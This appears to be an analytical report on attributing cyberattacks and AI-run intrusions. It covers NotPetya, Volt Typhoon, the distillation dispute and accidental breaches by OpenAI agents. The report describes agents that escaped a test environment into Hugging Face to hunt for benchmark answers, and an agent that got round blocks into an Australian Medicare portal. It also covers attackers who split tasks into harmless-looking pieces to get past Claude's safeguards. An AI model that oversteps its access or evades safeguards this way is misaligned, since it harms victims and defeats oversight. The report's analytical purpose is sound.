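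On 30 July 2020 the European Union imposed its first cyber sanctions, and its list included the GRU unit that it held responsible for NotPetya. SWP's *The Attribution Dividend* (2024) explains that the EU nevertheless insisted that sanctions were separate from attributing responsibility to a state, because each member government makes that decision for itself. This distinction is hard to maintain under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, since the GRU is an organ of the Russian state.

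Detailed public evidence came in October 2020, more than three years after the attack, when American prosecutors charged six officers of GRU Unit 74455 in the case that also covered Olympic Destroyer. Malik and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence in the indictment: the password-stealing tool Mimikatz, wiping code from the same group's earlier attacks, and infrastructure that overlapped with a 2016 intrusion at the World Anti-Doping Agency. Mimikatz is weak evidence because dozens of groups use it, but the other two are more informative.

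If the charges are true, Russia is responsible under Article 4 even if nobody finds an order from the Kremlin. However, the indictment charges the officers with crimes under American law, so even a conviction would not be a ruling against Russia. The 2018 accusation also did not stop Russian attacks. In 2020 the United States also blamed Russia for cyberattacks on Georgia.

### The Chinese position

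Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes gives the fullest Chinese account in the Carnegie volume. He writes that the United States can draw on internet companies, domain-name organisations and financial agencies on its own territory, while the accused state cannot see their records or check the evidence. The countries that accuse most often all belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. To Beijing, a public accusation looks like coercive diplomacy when private channels were open.

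Lu also sees a double standard. The United States has never renounced hacking for espionage, yet in 2014 it charged Chinese soldiers under its computer-crime laws. Lu says that China would sign a broader agreement under which both countries gave up cyber operations against each other, but that the United States regards such operations as a sovereign right. He makes similar complaints about private accusers. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that China had planted spyware in Supermicro's hardware, and Apple, a Supermicro business partner, told Congress that the story was false.

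Fan Yang argues that badly supported accusations are also ineffective. Accusers lose little by making them, so they are weak signals that the accused can dismiss as slander. He adds that a state that others constantly accuse will grow resentful and may eventually lash out. He proposes that governments hold confidential, time-limited talks before accusing anyone in public, as members of the World Trade Organization do before a formal dispute. Lu likewise asks for a buffer period, and for a multilateral body to handle attribution.

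An American reply in the volume's conclusion is that China's government controls its networks well enough to know whether the accusations are true, and understands that no country will expose its best sources to prove them. Security firms also have to warn their customers. The Chinese charge of hypocrisy is strongest for ordinary espionage, as Clapper's remark illustrates, and weaker for commercial theft, which China promised in 2015 not to commit.

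### Volt Typhoon and China's counter-accusations

In May 2023 Microsoft and the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies disclosed Volt Typhoon, a group that had been breaking into American infrastructure since mid-2021. Its targets included communications networks in the Pacific that the US military would need in a war with China. Microsoft judged with moderate confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis. SWP notes that such a judgement is hard to make on technical evidence alone, because an intruder who is keeping access for later leaves no damage to examine.

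China's computer virus response centre and the security company 360 responded with two reports that blamed a criminal ransomware group. Chinese officials repeatedly cited the reports and called the American disclosures a disinformation campaign by US intelligence. SWP doubts that a ransomware group was responsible, because such groups normally announce their break-ins to make victims pay, whereas Volt Typhoon stayed hidden. The Chinese reports offered no corroboration, so they do not meet the standard that Fan Yang sets for American accusers.

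Outsiders also have to rely on the judgement of Microsoft and the agencies in the American case, because the group left so few distinctive traces.

SWP found no perceptible change in the group's behaviour after the public accusations. Technical work had more effect. In January 2024 American authorities took down a network of hijacked home and office routers that the group used to disguise its traffic. That August, researchers reported that the group was using a previously unknown software flaw to get into internet providers. Attackers are reluctant to use such flaws, so defenders had probably made the group's work harder.

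### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually to make a cheaper model that can do much of what the original does. AI companies often do this with their own models. The dispute between the United States and China concerns Chinese companies that allegedly distilled American models in breach of the providers' terms of use.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes how commercial proxy services ran the accounts, mixed the distillation requests with unrelated traffic and replaced banned accounts within hours.

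Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains how Anthropic identified two of the companies responsible. Data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic used similar data and traces of the infrastructure, then checked the timing against MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched its requests to that model within 24 hours. Several kinds of evidence therefore pointed to MiniMax, and only the model provider could have collected most of it.

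The US government took up the accusation in April. In a White House memo, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that the campaigns relied on "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations* reports that the State Department then asked its diplomats to raise the matter abroad. That month, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee that the evidence of distillation by Chinese companies was strong (Toner (2026)).

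On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused, and alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens (the chunks of text that models process) since at least late 2024. The agencies listed the American models that each company had used and described a grey market of "transfer stations", proxy services that hide where requests come from. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy.

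The list for DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its models R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they give R1's release as early 2025. The error weakens the claim that these particular models made R1 possible, but it does not clear DeepSeek. OpenAI separately told Congress that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and get around its restrictions.

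How much distillation contributed is also disputed. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* notes that developers may use a commercial model only to build a small tool, which then produces the training data for another model, and asks whether the final product still counts as distilled. Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) urges policymakers to establish how much distillation adds to the threat before restricting anything. Provider logs can show who sent the requests, but not how much the resulting data improved a Chinese model.

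The advisory describes the state's role with the phrase "Likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out how limited this claim is, since a government can be aware of an activity without directing it. By contrast, an August 2025 advisory by CISA and its partners on intrusions into networks worldwide described the hackers as "state-sponsored". Journalists did not always keep the distinction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* names the country in its headline but Chinese companies in its first sentence.

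Awareness does not meet the test in Article 8, which requires instruction, direction or control. It is more relevant to due diligence, where a state's knowledge matters, but Washington would then have to show that the harm was serious, that China failed to take feasible measures, and that distillation would have been unlawful if the Chinese state had done it. The last is hard to show because a breach of a company's terms of use is not obviously a breach of international law. Under the 2015 agreement, "knowingly support" would require evidence of support as well as knowledge, and Just Security notes that it is a novel question whether a model's outputs are trade secrets.

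Evidence that the Chinese state benefits from the companies' work does not establish that the state directed it. CNAS (2026) reports that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek's technology. The military could buy such a system without having ordered the methods used to develop that technology.

Washington can impose penalties without settling whether a state is responsible. Just Security argues that the United States could restrict exports to the companies if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that they threaten its security or foreign policy interests. This threshold is fairly low, and it concerns the companies rather than the Chinese government.

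Beijing rejected the advisory the next day. According to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), the Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and said that companies worldwide use distillation. It also accused the United States of seeking an AI monopoly and threatened countermeasures if Washington suppressed Chinese firms. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Both ministries denied the accusation in general terms without addressing the claims about individual companies. The double-standards argument has some support in America. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has pointed out that Anthropic trained its own models on internet data without permission.

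Analysts at Fudan University suggest that Washington has used the issue to unite its branches of government behind one agenda. The timing added to such suspicions, because the memo and the advisory each came weeks before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. The timing does not show whether the companies did what Anthropic says they did.

### Testing the three-level proposal

Malik and colleagues require matching traces for technical attribution and set tests for their other two levels. Operational attribution requires a documented authorisation that identifies the unit or commander who deployed the system. Command attribution requires that the commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to prevent its unlawful use. The table applies their scheme to the three disputes. The distillation row extends the scheme, which they wrote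 for autonomous weapons.

| Case | Technical: whose system acted? | Operational: who deployed it? | Command: who answers for the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Malik and colleagues: resolved, Russia | Malik and colleagues: undocumented, although prosecutors name a unit and six officers | Malik and colleagues: undocumented |
| Volt Typhoon | Malik and colleagues: weak, although the US attributes it to China | Malik and colleagues: undocumented | Malik and colleagues: unresolvable |
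| Distillation | Awkward fit: the companies sent requests to American models | Six named companies, on the agencies' account | The agencies allege no state command |

NotPetya shows a weakness in the operational test. The indictment identifies the people who allegedly built and released the worm, but the case fails the test because nobody has published an authorisation. Secret services almost never publish them, so nearly every covert operation will fail at this level, whatever else investigators find. A test that accepted other evidence of who launched an attack would distinguish NotPetya from Volt Typhoon, where the public record names no comparable officers.

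The missing findings also matter less for state responsibility than they appear to in the table. If GRU officers released NotPetya, the attack is Russia's act under Article 4, even if nobody identifies the commander. Malik and colleagues take their command test from the Rome Statute, the treaty on individual criminal responsibility, so a missing finding on that test may protect a general from prosecution without protecting the state.

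Volt Typhoon is a poor example of the AI-enabled incidents the proposal covers. Malik and colleagues call it the most AI-intensive of their cases, but SWP's account describes hijacked routers and ordinary administrative tools, with no AI system choosing targets.

The separation is most useful in the distillation dispute, because it keeps strong evidence against companies from being treated as evidence against the Chinese government. But the proposal has no level for the agencies' only allegation about that government, that it probably knew what the companies were doing. Investigators assessing that claim would need evidence of what officials knew, when they knew it and whether they could have stopped the companies.

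## Intrusions run by AI for human attackers

Much of technical attribution consists of recognising people by how they work. This gets harder when a person sets the goal of an intrusion and an AI agent does most of the hacking, because most of the traces in the victim's network come from the agent.

Dekel and Fakterman (2026) studied such intrusions for Unit 42 in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*. They tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*. The attackers first planted a web shell, a small script that gives an intruder remote control of a web server, and then handed over to an AI agent. People still made the strategic choices, such as targeting a payment system, while the agent explored the network, collected passwords and moved from machine to machine. The median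 gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a person was typing and 1.4 seconds once an agent took over.

Human attackers do more in some campaigns than in others. In one that Unit 42 described in July 2026, the operator sent the agent a single instruction over Telegram, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*. When the agent got stuck on one kind of software, it compared other products and chose a new target itself. At the other extreme, one attacker used AI only to develop tools and scripts, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), which covers TrendAI's study of three servers that attackers had left open to the internet.

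### Human markers that weaken

Awkward wording in a phishing e-mail used to be a clue to its author's native language, but language models write fluently in most languages an attacker might need. One platform that TrendAI examined could produce forms and fake login pages in Japanese, so good Japanese on such a page is no longer a sign that any of the attackers speak it.

An agent can work through the night at no extra cost, so working hours are weaker evidence of where a team lives. The people who direct it still sleep, so analysts could in principle separate slow human typing from the agent's faster typing and use only the human activity to estimate a time zone. That might work for campaigns in which people kept giving orders, but a single Telegram message provides almost no timing evidence.

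Attackers' personal habits are also less visible, because an agent chooses each command based on what it has just found instead of following a team's fixed routine. In one of the Unit 42 campaigns, an agent tried five ways to gain higher privileges, one after another. Investigators may therefore confuse two groups that rent the same model, or mistake one group that changes models for two.

Recurring tools also become less useful for attribution. Agents can write new code for each victim, and Faisal concludes that this leaves no stable fingerprints to tie an attack to a particular group. The software that attackers reuse is often open source. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, mentions two such frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, which Google observed in activity against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across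 Asia. These frameworks coordinate one or more agents and are meant for penetration testing, in which a client hires someone to attack the client's systems.

Even the choice of victims can mislead investigators. If an agent picks targets because their software is common and vulnerable, the list of victims reveals little about what information its operator wanted.

The servers, domain names and accounts behind an attack are more reliable evidence, because people usually still rent and register them. Experienced attackers also keep some of their routines. The operator who used AI only to develop tools had run at least six campaigns since January 2026, and TrendAI's researchers could recognise established practices for automating work and managing evidence.

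### Traces that agents leave

AI agents explain their actions more than human intruders do. In every campaign that Unit 42 tracked, the agents put section headers in their shell commands and wrote overly descriptive comments. In more than half of the campaigns, their scripts also contained notes explaining each step and the reason for it.

"Every campaign" needs some care, because Unit 42 was studying intrusions that it had already recognised as the work of agents. If the headers helped it recognise them, it would have missed agents that left none. Still, similar traces appear in other cases. On one of the servers in the Japanese cases, TrendAI found reports on at least 19 organisations, all in the same format and each with an index of evidence. In a case from September 2026, Unit 42 found simultaneous calls to several AI models, files that agents used to pass information to one another,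 and scripts that it judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. The attacker had also told the agent to leave the victim an 80-page audit of its own security. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the attacker in the same intrusion also claimed to have used AI, but this is the weakest evidence, since attackers like to impress people.

Models also make characteristic mistakes. On 21 October 2026, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language used on many websites. Hundreds of supposed exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) appeared within days, and Otto reports that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. Because a model's recurring mistakes turn up wherever anybody uses it, they don't identify an individual attacker the way a programmer's own recurring mistakes can.

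Headers, comments and typical errors therefore help to show that an agent took part, but do much less to show whose agent it was. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro in *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that analysts can assume every attacker now uses AI in some capacity. Suppose ten groups are equally likely to have carried out an intrusion. If all ten use agents that write section headers, finding the headers leaves the probability for each group at 10 per cent. If analysts instead find a framework that only three of the ten use, the probability for each of those three rises to about 33 per cent. That helps narrow the search but doesn't justify naming anyone, and the evidence weakens if more groups download the framework.

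Prompts and session histories are more informative because they can show what the operator asked for. Attackers sometimes leave them on their own machines. In the July 2026 case, Unit 42 recovered ten entries from the attacker's use of Claude Code, all connection tests and similar housekeeping. It also found signs that the attacker had used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in folders for developing exploits, but the settings limited what the program stored and no chat logs survived. Unit 42 could not confirm that Codex had done the work.

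### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. According to the report it published that November, attackers had targeted about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. They had split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own and told the model it was working for a legitimate security firm. Egan and Nie (2026), in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They’re Happening*, call this the first known large-scale campaign with minimal human involvement.

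Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but outsiders cannot check this because only Anthropic has the logs. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to decide whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it, and what data to take. The percentage describes the volume of work and is a poor guide to responsibility, because the remaining 10 to 20 per cent included the decisions that a court would care about most. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret.

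Anthropic said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, was responsible, but it did not publish its evidence. Security researchers also complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which other firms needed to search their own records for the same attackers or test whether GTG-1002 was a group they already followed under another name.

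This criticism is strongest against the attribution. Readers have good reason to believe the campaign took place, because Anthropic could see the attackers' requests directly and had little to gain from reporting that criminals or spies had misused its product so successfully (although some critics saw the report as advertising). The link to the Chinese state is harder to establish. Logs might contain a list of targets that would suit an intelligence service, or connections from servers that analysts had seen before, but neither would show who gave the orders. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic had evidence of this kind or something better.

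A provider can publish more than that without making its logs public. Three months later, in the distillation dispute, Anthropic outlined how it had connected accounts to particular Chinese companies.

### exploit_agent

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) describes a system that Google's analysts named exploit_agent. They found it on a staging server (a machine where attackers keep tools and stolen data) that its owner had left exposed. The evidence came from the attackers' server, whereas Anthropic had relied on its own records.

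When a software company publishes a patch, anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, which remains on every machine without the patch. Riley (2026) explains in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the system exploit_agent made this comparison continuously for popular web applications, drafted an exploit when it found a likely flaw, and ran the exploit automatically. It used several commercial models as well as models on the attackers' own machines.

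Accounts differ on how much of the attack the system automated. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that it found the flaw, wrote the exploit and used it to get in. Otto's article describes an attack run "end-to-end" by AI, with no human involved at any stage. Google's narrower wording is safer, because somebody had to set up the server and supply the keys for the commercial models. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, exploring networks and planting web shells, but their presence does not establish that the system used them without help.

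Google's analysts found victims' data on the server, which suggested that the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. They also found comments in Russian, including an instruction in a configuration file to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat".

Those comments are the basis for calling the users Russian-speaking, and Google did not name a group or a state. Information Age wrote that a Russian speaker may have developed the framework, operated it, or both. Russian is an everyday language in several countries, and both criminals and intelligence officers use it. The developer and the operator may also be different people, because frameworks change hands. The comments could also be forged, like the Lazarus header in Olympic Destroyer.

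The comment's wording suggests that a chatbot may have written it while helping someone set up the system, since programming assistants often advise users to keep secret keys out of the conversation. If so, Russian was probably the language that person was using with the chatbot. That would still be a clue, but anyone could produce it by asking for comments in Russian.

The other traces do not point to a state either. One of the scripts removed web shells that rival attackers had installed, which is at least as consistent with criminals competing for the same servers as with an intelligence service. A government might be interested in French media, but the entertainment and education sites make that explanation less plausible.

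More Russian text would strengthen the evidence that the attackers spoke Russian, but it would not settle whether a state was involved. VMRay's *Execution-Level Analysis of a Russian-Speaking Multi-Operator Intrusion Campaign* examines a shared console with a mostly Russian interface, where operators were told to write in Russian and the software labelled human and agent entries separately. A team's daily workspace is better evidence of its language than a few comments. However, the console added up points for successful exploits, which would fit a hacking competition as well as a real campaign.

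### Why the evidence sits with model providers

A company investigating a break-in sees only the attack on its own systems. The model provider may see every intrusion the same account has attempted, along with the prompts, account details, payment records and the customer's IP addresses. In the Anthropic case, a single victim would have had trouble discovering that about thirty organisations were targeted.

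Security companies that also run models now use both kinds of evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) based its May report on its Mandiant unit's investigations at victims and on insights from Gemini, Google's own model. Its September report drew in part on activity detected by the company's platform defences, according to CyberInsider. Google's November findings included a contractor using Gemini to help build a platform meant to run more than 100,000 social media accounts. An investigator who started from the victims could hardly have found the platform, because it was still being built.

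Even when provider logs exist, each provider sees only the calls to its own models, so each company whose models exploit_agent used would have a record of only part of its work. Account records can also lead investigators to the wrong person. In one of TrendAI's three cases, the attackers were targeting AI services to get large amounts of cheap computing for running models. If they attack someone else through a hijacked service, the provider's records will lead investigators to the service's owner, who is also a victim.

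A provider's evidence is also harder to share with outsiders than a victim's. A victim can show an outside expert copies of the disks from its network, but a provider's logs contain other customers' private conversations and reveal how it detects abuse. Most outsiders therefore have to take the provider's word, as they did with GTG-1002. A government that wanted to accuse another state on this basis would be relying on a private company with its own commercial interests.

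### When attackers run open-weight models

When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, investigators lose the prompts, the account and payment trail, and the provider's view across several victims. There is also no account to suspend. Canaries, distinctive signals placed where an agent will read them, fail too, because they work only if a provider can search its logs for them.

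Egan and Nie argue that Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign only because the attackers used its platform, and that most AI-enabled attacks will be less visible. They add that skilled attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and that Washington has no means of cooperating with the Chinese companies that make the leading ones. Cooperation would not close this gap in visibility, because no developer, Chinese or American, can see what someone does with a downloaded copy.

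The attackers' own machines may still hold the missing records. TrendAI was able to examine three servers only because the attackers had left them exposed. The servers contained tools, target lists, logs and command histories, which is about as much evidence as an investigator can hope to get without an arrest. The researchers still could not establish which AI models the attackers were using, and they found no evidence that the three cases shared an operator.

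### Harder to attribute, or easier?

Faisal thinks attribution is getting harder because agents produce new code for each attack. Google's analysts say that agents left to run freely leave a noisy trail, which for now makes them easier to detect. Both can be true, because detecting an agent does not identify the people behind it. How much an investigator can learn depends on which records are available.

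| Question | Victim's network | Provider's logs | Attacker's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system acted? | Often signs of an agent, seldom the model | The exact model, if the provider can find the session | Often the framework, sometimes the model |
| Which operator ran it? | Servers and domain names, with weaker personal clues than before | An account and payment details, which may be false or stolen | Working language, files and links to other victims |
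| Who directed the operator? | Very little | Prompts that may show the goal, but seldom who set it | Occasionally messages or instructions |

None of the three will normally show whether a state answers for the attack, so governments still need other intelligence for that.

Attackers may not keep leaving so much evidence, since they can easily tell an agent to omit comments and headers. Provider logs are more durable because the attacker cannot delete them, but a careful attacker can avoid creating them by using an open-weight model. Exposed servers provide evidence only when an attacker makes a mistake.

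The published cases probably make AI-run attacks look easier to trace than they are, since investigators learn most from attackers who leave servers open or rent a model from a company that monitors for abuse. Even well-documented cases have gaps. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) describes an AI-assisted campaign of 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, in which Unit 42 could not link every operation to a specific target.

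An intelligence service that has read these reports can run its own model, keep its server closed and have its agent write comments in another country's language. Analysts would then have to rely on the servers and domain names it used, and on what another government's spies had found out.

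## Incidents that nobody intended

In most of the intrusions described so far, somebody wanted the attack and investigators had to find out who. When an AI agent breaks into a system that its operator never meant it to touch, the operator may not know about it. Investigators usually need the operator's records to establish that nobody ordered the intrusion, because they can't tell this from the victim's network.

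### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents running two OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment and into part of Hugging Face's production systems, where they took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and were looking for the answers to it.

Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out without knowing whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Within hours, the company had a timeline, indicators of compromise and a list of the credentials that the intruders had touched, and it had separated real damage from decoy activity. It estimates that this work would usually take days.

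Hugging Face could not identify the model from the log. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had run the whole campaign, apparently with software made for security research. It thought the model might be a commercial one that somebody had tricked out of its safeguards, or an unrestricted open-weight one. In both cases, it was assuming that somebody wanted to attack. In fact, a developer was testing an unreleased model with some of its safeguards off, which is a good reason for analysts to include an accident among the explanations they test. Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

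Safety filters hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first gave its log to leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests. An investigator has to submit real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish this from an attacker asking for help. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. A smaller victim might not have had that option. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters.

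Meanwhile OpenAI was investigating its own agents' behaviour. The table follows the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags odd network activity. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue. | |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline. Testing resumes on 7 July. | |
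| 11–13 July | | Agents are inside the production systems. |
| 16 July | | The company discloses the intrusion and names no suspect. |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. | |
| 19 July | Another alert leads staff to stop ExploitGym. Nothing yet points to Hugging Face. | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contact the company. | The company has already replaced two of those credentials. |
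| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. | |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts the first contact on 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. On either date, OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials they had found in files from an account at a third company, where the agents had been storing material. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account in its own investigation.

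The three matches are not equally strong. Some of the credentials the agents used were exposed on the internet, so two unrelated intruders could have found the same ones. OpenAI concluded only that the credential match made a common incident "possible". The server name is much better evidence, although somebody who wanted to frame OpenAI could have planted it in Hugging Face's logs. That person would also have had to put Hugging Face's credentials where OpenAI's staff would find them. Each company had collected its records before the two compared notes, so the matches do not share one origin, unlike three traces from a leaked toolkit. But there was no agent identifier or canary to link the records, so the comparison depended on the two companies happening to talk.

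The Record noticed that Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July and OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, described different ways into Hugging Face's systems. A reader with only those two statements might have wondered whether they were about the same intrusion. OpenAI's longer report later placed both in one sequence of events.

The finding that nobody ordered the intrusion rests mainly on records from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, several facts would be strange in a deliberate attack. The agents attacked OpenAI's systems too. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, when the company had no reason to prepare an excuse. The agents' apparent motive is also consistent with the tasks they discussed with one another, 93 per cent of which were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike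 check its key findings and let METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, assess the models' behaviour.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". His company had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and The Record could not establish whether the company would withdraw the complaint.

### The Medicare portal

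Hugging Face knew it had an intruder, but the Australian government learned of a similar break-in only when OpenAI told it, twelve weeks later.

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's research team was using an internal model to look up public spending on medicines, according to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The agent was repeatedly blocked and found a way round the blocks into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website where Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme, publishes health spending figures. The agent read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

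Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. It dates the breach to between four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, which was still 18 June in California. The agent had first tried, and failed, to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. (The Associated Press story in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, which is apparently a slip.)

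OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review covering "billions" of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September it e-mailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public. It explained that an OpenAI model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and offered a briefing. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the e-mail the following afternoon.

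On 15 September, Services Australia's security team confirmed that the flaw was real and told the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the government's main cyber defence body. The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, heard at the end of that week, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Gallagher said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two days later.

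The delays had different causes. For up to eight weeks, neither side knew about the breach, and the government's inquiry was to examine why Australian security agencies had also missed it. OpenAI then knew for four weeks without telling the victim. After that, the news took nine days to move through the Australian government to the prime minister's office, partly because the report of a break-in looked like a report of a flaw.

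According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" because the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. Albanese nevertheless called the incident unacceptable and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the way the company had sent the notification. He also set up a taskforce, referred the incident to a parliamentary committee and sought advice on whether to involve the federal police.

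In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and conceded that the company should have told the government sooner, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its taskforce's review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that one recommendation asks the government to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. The review also raised options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such offences usually punish an organisation for not stopping an act, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company meant to break in.

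A journalist asked Albanese whether the AI had started this itself or a state was behind it. Australian investigators could not determine that from the server. They could use it to see which files the agent had read and check that against OpenAI's account, but Marles's statement that the agent "wasn't asked to" do it depended on OpenAI's records of what its researchers had asked for.

### How many go unnoticed

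The Medicare delay was not unusual. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, although it repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was "ethical". OpenAI had meanwhile warned over 100 organisations about unintended activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

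When the traces are public, outsiders sometimes identify an incident before the AI's operator discloses it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings. A day later, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Few victims keep a public record of every change to their systems, so most would depend on the operator to search its logs and admit responsibility.

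These cases all come from a company that searched its logs and published what it found. A developer without such a list may have had fewer incidents or may have searched less carefully.

### Which agent, and which step

Knowing whose agents did the damage does not explain what went wrong. In a system of many agents, one may make a mistake that does no harm until another acts on it several hundred steps later. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the search for the responsible agent and step.

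*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) gives an exact definition of the cause of a failed run. An agent's action at a given step is a decisive error if replacing it with the correct action, and letting the run continue from there, makes the run succeed. When a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Suppose three agents plan a trip in July. The first takes the ferry times from the winter timetable, the second builds an itinerary around them, and the third checks the itinerary and approves it. The traveller misses the ferry. Either a correct look-up or a more careful final check would have prevented this, but the look-up gets the blame because it came first. An engineer might still prefer to fix the checker, since a better checker would catch other mistakes too.

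The benchmark contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, and the researchers then asked language models to identify both. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 14.2 per cent for the best method for naming the step, and some methods did worse than guessing.

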